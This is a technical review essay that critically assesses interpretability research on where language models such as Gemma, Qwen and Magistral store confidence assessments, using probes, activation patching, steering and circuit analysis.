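Qwen's probes reached an AUROC of 0.961 when predicting the verdict, against a baseline of 0.860, and 0.679 when predicting whether a changed wrong answer became right, against a baseline of 0.575. The main text reports 0.774 against 0.568 for all wrong answers, but an appendix table gives that baseline as 0.719. The appendix gives the gain as 0.055, which matches only the higher baseline.

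The other task was MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The researchers analysed only the 3,395 neutral trials, because Gemma almost never revised the others. Gemma's d′ there was just 0.53. A probe at the line break predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.868 and successful revisions of wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.862.

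The second figure looks much stronger than the 0.614 on TriviaQA, but about 90% of these 663 revisions succeeded, so it depends on only about 70 failures. Also, only two labels remain once Gemma rejects "neutral". A probe could do well by detecting which kind of sentence pair Gemma tends to relabel correctly, without representing more generally which errors Gemma can fix.

Tests across the two tasks support this more modest interpretation. A verdict probe trained on MNLI reached 0.934 on TriviaQA, but one trained on TriviaQA reached only 0.587 on MNLI. For successful revisions of wrong answers, transfer was close to chance in both directions. The study reports no causal tests on MNLI, so the evidence that the line break affects error detection comes entirely from TriviaQA.

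### Confidence or an early verdict

The verdict probe's output at the line break correlated at 0.91 with the verdict's log-odds, but at only 0.60 with stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the verdict is already present before the instruction to verify, and that the instruction then triggers its readout. One could object that this signal is an early verdict, not confidence.

The two correlations are less informative than they look because the researchers trained the probe to predict the verdict, and a probe trained on ratings would follow ratings more closely. The verdict's log-odds and stated confidence also correlated at 0.60, about as well as Gemma's ratings agreed across two prompts in the ratings study. A single stored assessment could therefore produce both outputs on TriviaQA, and the prompts could explain the differences.

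The MNLI results are harder to reconcile with a single assessment. The correlation between stated confidence and the verdict's log-odds fell to 0.09, and Gemma was on average more confident in the wrong answers it endorsed than in the correct ones. Activations at the line break still predicted the verdict well. On this task, at least, the decoded signal matches Gemma's agreement with the answer much more closely than its reported confidence.

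*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a dominant direction in several models' activations that encodes both how good something is and whether the model assents to a factual claim. If the signal at the line break is one of assent, it could support a "Y" and, in many cases, a high rating. This would also explain why the signal estimates the chance of being right so poorly. The verdict's average log-odds of 14.2 correspond to less than one chance in a million of error, yet the model endorses most of its mistakes.

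The two studies find effects at the same token, but they don't establish that the same signal causes them. The error-detection study trained new probes on the verdict, and its patches replaced the whole activation, which could hold one assessment or several. A direct test would be to add the rating prompt's high-confidence steering direction to the activation at the line break in the verification prompt. If Gemma then endorsed more answers, and a direction built from "Y" and "N" verdicts also moved the ratings, a shared signal would be the natural explanation. If each direction affected only the kind of output it was built from, the line break would hold several judgements about an answer.

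## Other models, reasoning traces and other locations

Most of the evidence about confidence ratings comes from one model, Gemma 3 27B, rating its answers to TriviaQA questions on a ten-class scale. Kumaran and colleagues repeated parts of the work with a different scale, two more datasets and two more models. Other groups have studied stated confidence, but mostly at other positions in the prompt.

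### Repeating the rating experiments

The table shows whether each intervention at the line break changed the rating more than the same intervention at the next-token control.

| Setting | Steering | Restoration | Ablation | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 0 to 100 scale, TriviaQA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TriviaQA | Yes, but weaker than in Gemma | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma, BigMath | Not reported | Yes | Plotted only | Yes |
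| Gemma, MMLU | Not reported | Yes | Plotted only | Uncertain |
| Magistral Small 24B, TriviaQA | Not reported | Yes | No | Yes, mainly upwards |

For the 0 to 100 scale and for Qwen, the researchers report the effect at each position's best layer. They do the same for the control, so the comparison is fair. In both settings, the line break had its effect in earlier layers than the final prompt token. They tested all 28 of Qwen's layers, so they couldn't have missed a narrow peak there, though they might have in Gemma.

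Steering may have been weaker in Qwen because the researchers had to build its steering vector from "Unlikely" and "Likely" trials, a narrower contrast in confidence. Scaling kept this from shortening the vector, but when two groups of trials differ less in confidence, chance differences between them make up a larger share of the vector.

Gemma solved only 40.2% of the mathematics problems in BigMath. Restoration and swaps worked there too, so they don't depend on the model usually being right.

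The evidence from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, is weaker than the main text suggests. Kumaran and colleagues write that the pattern held across all datasets. But in the caption for the MMLU swaps, they call the rise in low-confidence recipients the dominant effect, then describe the trend in that same direction as visible but not significant. Taken literally, the caption means that neither direction reached significance. The second mention could be a mistake for the opposite direction, in which case confident donors raised ratings but unconfident donors didn't reliably lower them. Either way, the MMLU result doesn't reproduce the two-way transfer found with TriviaQA.

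No one has reported replicating the attention-blocking result outside Gemma and TriviaQA. This gap is important because blocking gave the best evidence that the model uses the line break in an undisturbed run. The abstract in the conference listing for Kumaran and colleagues names only Gemma and Qwen, so they probably added Magistral, BigMath and MMLU later. That may be why they report fewer tests for these additions.

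### Adapting the experiments to a reasoning model

Magistral Small, an open-weight model from Mistral AI with 24 billion parameters and 40 layers, writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers let it write up to 1,024 tokens per question, then pasted this reasoning trace and the final answer into the rating prompt. The line break after the answer is again the post-answer token.

The trace usually contains the answer too, so corrupting only the answer would achieve little here. For the question about a hare's nest, for example, the answer "form" appears at the end of the trace. The researchers therefore replaced the embeddings of the question, the whole trace and the answer with averages, and left the line break and the rating instructions intact.

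Restoration is a harder test in Magistral in one respect, because the question was corrupted too. In Gemma, the question stayed intact, so later tokens could have compared it with a restored copy of the answer. Restoring the line break in Magistral still brought back a substantial part of the rating, while restoring the next-token control brought back none of it. The line break's activation must therefore have held information about the question and answer together, or at least a sign that the prompt contained a sensible response.

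The second possibility, which also complicates the Gemma result, is even harder to dismiss for Magistral. About 92% of Magistral's ratings were "Almost certain", so that rating may be its default for any sensible response. The restoration trials also came from the top of the scale.

The bunched ratings also left few low-confidence trials. Magistral rated 4,998 answers, so only about 400 can have fallen below the top class, "Almost certain". The swap experiment used 400 low-confidence recipients. Unless it reused some trials, they included almost every trial rated below the top class, and some may have had ratings as high as 0.85.

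Swaps at the line break shifted Magistral's ratings towards the donor's confidence, much more clearly for low-confidence recipients than for high-confidence ones. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the high-confidence trials were too close to the ceiling to be informative, but a ceiling would not stop those ratings from falling.

Two other explanations seem more plausible. Magistral may be so biased towards "Almost certain" that this rating remains the top class even after a real drop in confidence. The logit difference would then fall even where the rating stayed the same. Alternatively, the reasoning trace may still supply a high-confidence signal that outweighs the donor's low-confidence one.

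### Confidence along the trace

In Magistral, ablating the line break disrupted the ratings no more than ablating the next-token control did, but ablating the final prompt token disrupted them substantially. To find out why, the researchers fitted probes at ten evenly spaced points along the reasoning trace. The probes predicted more of the variation in the ratings towards the end of the trace. The share they predicted peaked at the last token, usually a full stop, where it was about as high as at the line break.

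Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the trace holds a redundant copy, which the final prompt token can retrieve directly when they ablate the line break. This is plausible, but a probe can't show that the model uses the trace this way. Ablating the line break and the last trace token together would test it, as would blocking later tokens from attending to the trace, but Kumaran and colleagues report neither experiment.

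The trace's wording may also express confidence. For example, it might contain "I'm not sure, but" or go back and forth between two candidates. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave the reasoning of DeepSeek R1-32B, another reasoning model, to a separate reader model, which reconstructed very similar confidence ratings from the text alone. Kumaran and colleagues checked Gemma's short answers for hedging, but they report no such check for Magistral's traces. Some of the information their probes detected could therefore summarize doubts that the model had already written down.

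This weakens the storage claim considerably for reasoning models. The line break holds information that can shift the rating, but Magistral doesn't need the information to be there, and the experiments don't show that the model normally uses it from there. The model may still assess its answer before anyone asks for a rating, but that assessment would be spread across the trace, partly in words that any reader could use.

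### Circuits at the final token

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that make a model state high confidence in a wrong answer. They mainly tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on questions from PopQA, NQOpen and MMLU. Each model answered a question and, in a second step, rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

For each wrong answer, they made a second version of the prompt with the correct answer in its place. They measured the model's leaning towards high ratings with

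$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{H}} z_c - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{L}} z_c$$

where *z* is the logit of a rating's first token, 𝓗 contains six ratings from 70 to 99, and 𝓛 contains six from 0 to 30. Changes in *L* correlated with changes in the stated rating at 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama.

They then kept only the cases in which the correct answer sharply *lowered* the model's confidence. Within these, they scored every connection between two components, *a* and *b*:

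$$\text{score}(a \to b) = \left(\text{out}_a^{\text{wrong}} - \text{out}_a^{\text{correct}}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\text{in}_b}\right|_{x_k}$$

The first factor is the change in *a*'s output between the two versions of the prompt. The second is how strongly *L* responds to *b*'s input, averaged over five points between the two versions, because the response at a single point can be near zero even for an important component.

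In Qwen, the highest-scoring components were almost all MLP blocks in layers 24 to 35 of 36. In Llama, two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 and several MLP blocks in later layers mattered most. Removing the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of *L*. The highest-scoring components were mostly the same across datasets.

### Whether lower calibration error means better ratings

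Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the top ten components while the model gave its rating. One method replaced the components' outputs with an average, and the other subtracted part of an overconfidence direction. The table gives the expected calibration error at the best steering strength in each case.

| Model and dataset | Before | Average | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
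| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |

These are large reductions, but ratings can have a low calibration error without separating right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the rating and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), and it penalises both poor calibration and poor separation.

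For Llama on PopQA, raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced the calibration error from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161, so the ratings must have become less able to separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 20% of the time and its rating is always 20%, its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.16. The components clearly influence how high the ratings are, but the calibration results don't show that correcting them makes the ratings more informative.

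### A store or a readout

These findings are compatible with the model storing confidence at an earlier token. Zhao and colleagues ablated and steered components only at the final prompt token, so they could not have detected a signal at the line break. Attention must bring any information about the answer to the final prompt token before the MLP blocks there can use it. The late MLP blocks are therefore best understood as part of the readout, which turns what the model has retrieved or computed into a number.

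The layers in Qwen 2.5 7B, which both groups studied, are consistent with this. The top components were in layers 18 to 27, whereas restoring the line break for error detection worked earlier, at layer 15. But just-in-time computation would also end with late components at the final prompt token, so the order doesn't show which hypothesis is right.

In Llama, several early MLP blocks had high scores, but ablating them at the final prompt token did nothing. Zhao and colleagues regard them as relays. However, if the scores covered every token position, as their definition of the graph suggests, these blocks might instead have acted at the answer tokens or just after them, which the ablation did not affect.

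Their control experiments also address what the rating evaluates. In one case, Qwen gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect" when the correct answer was "politician". They repeated the analysis with four kinds of substitute answer.

| Substitute answer | Example | Average change in *L* | Top ten components shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Correct, other wording | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
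| Plausible but wrong | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated, similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit reflects the answer the model has committed to and is largely insensitive to whether that answer is correct. However, they had selected cases in which the correct answer lowered the model's confidence. The model probably rates its own wrong answer above the alternatives in these cases, so any alternative should lower its confidence. A circuit that evaluates how well an answer fits the question would produce the same pattern if it relied on the same errors. When they analysed cases in which the correct answer *raised* confidence, they found a different circuit that shared none of the top ten components.

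The overlap between the components a model uses to answer questions and those it uses to estimate its uncertainty depends on the kind of uncertainty. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied probes that estimate whether a model has the answer to a question. According to Kumaran and colleagues' summary, the same components contribute to these estimates and to answering accurately. Zhao and colleagues found much less overlap for stated confidence in Qwen2.5-3B, where only three of the top ten components for rating confidence were also among the top ten for recalling facts (an overlap score of 0.18).

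Older work studies the probabilities of ordinary next tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies neurons in the last MLP layer that make the model's predictions more or less spread out. Some do this by changing the scale of the final activation, others by moving the prediction towards or away from common tokens. Their effect on the output doesn't explain where a model's assessment of an answer comes from.

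### Ratings given before any answer

Miao and Ungar asked models to rate how likely they were to solve a problem, without having them solve it. The prompt contained no answer, so there was no post-answer token. Steering could still change the models' ratings. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B's average rating was 48 out of 100 without steering, 88 with the strongest upward steering and 18 with the strongest downward steering.

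A model can therefore produce a rating from the question alone. When it also has an answer, the rating may combine this estimate with an evaluation of the answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* reports that ratings given after answering were almost always better calibrated and better at predicting correctness than ratings given beforehand, but the gains were generally modest and were largest in mathematics.

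Miao and Ungar added a steering vector up to 75% as long as the average activation, whereas Kumaran and colleagues used 6% or 15%. Miao and Ungar's result shows that the direction can control the rating, but such a large vector is more likely to push the activation outside its normal range.

Miao and Ungar found that the probe weights for stated confidence and accuracy were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer. Groups of ten directions for each quantity were also about as far apart as random groups. But when Miao and Ungar compared differences between average activations, the cosine in Qwen2.5-7B reached +0.26 if the model only had to rate itself and −0.63 if it also had to solve the problem. Both values are far from what chance would produce in thousands of dimensions, so the two quantities are related by this measure.

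Miao and Ungar call the negative relationship "reasoning contamination". However, their joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The effect must therefore come from the instruction to solve the problem or from the model's preparation for solving it. This is another reason to test more than one prompt in the rating experiments, since a steering direction from one prompt may relate differently to accuracy in another.

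### When almost every rating is the same

Small models often give nearly every answer the highest confidence rating. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B answered 57.2% of 1,000 TriviaQA questions correctly but gave 97.7% of its answers the highest rating. The ratings predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.55, close to chance. A probe at the last answer token in a middle layer reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the same questions.

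The patching experiments would hardly work on this model. With only 23 answers below the ceiling, a researcher couldn't build a reliable low-confidence average or find enough donors for swaps. A probe for the rating would have almost no variation to predict. The model has information about whether its answer is right, but its ratings barely reflect it, so evidence of a stored assessment wouldn't show that the assessment controls the rating.

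The study then trained the model to state better ratings, setting each target by how many of ten sampled answers were correct. Following the pre-registered plan, it trained only on questions whose most common answer was correct. This left almost no low targets, and the AUROC fell to 0.51. Removing this filter, a departure from the plan, raised the AUROC to 0.77. With shuffled targets it was 0.50, so learning the format alone can't explain the improvement.

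The improved model used almost only two ratings, 5% and 95%, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points. Its ratings still vary, so it would be a good subject for the patching experiments. Restoring the line break in the model before and after training could show whether training created a new assessment or connected an existing one to the rating. The study probed only the last answer token and the token before the answer, so it provides no evidence about the line break.

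### How independent the evidence is

Dharshan Kumaran led the studies on ratings and error detection, as well as related work on when models withhold an answer, including *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. The ratings study's six authors all work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma, and they disclose this as a conflict of interest.

As of early October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the restoration or swap results at the post-answer token. Zhao and colleagues, Miao and Ungar, and the Gemma 3 4B study cite the finding but did not test it. The closest recent work may be *Not One Belief* (2026), which fits a probe to Qwen2.5-7B's activations after its first answer and tracks the probe's output as the user replies. It does not track the model's stated ratings.

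The replications by Kumaran and colleagues can't make up for this, because their designs are mostly the same. Even the Magistral prompt begins by presenting an earlier response, and all the restoration experiments described in detail corrupt the prompt with average embeddings. If either choice produces a misleading result, it could do so in every model.

Zhao and colleagues' paired prompts would suit an independent test because their model answers in one turn and rates in the next, and both prompts contain a real answer. A researcher could copy the activation just after the model's own confident answer into the prompt with the less trusted substitute. Running this in Llama would also extend the test to a model family that Kumaran and colleagues' ratings study didn't include.
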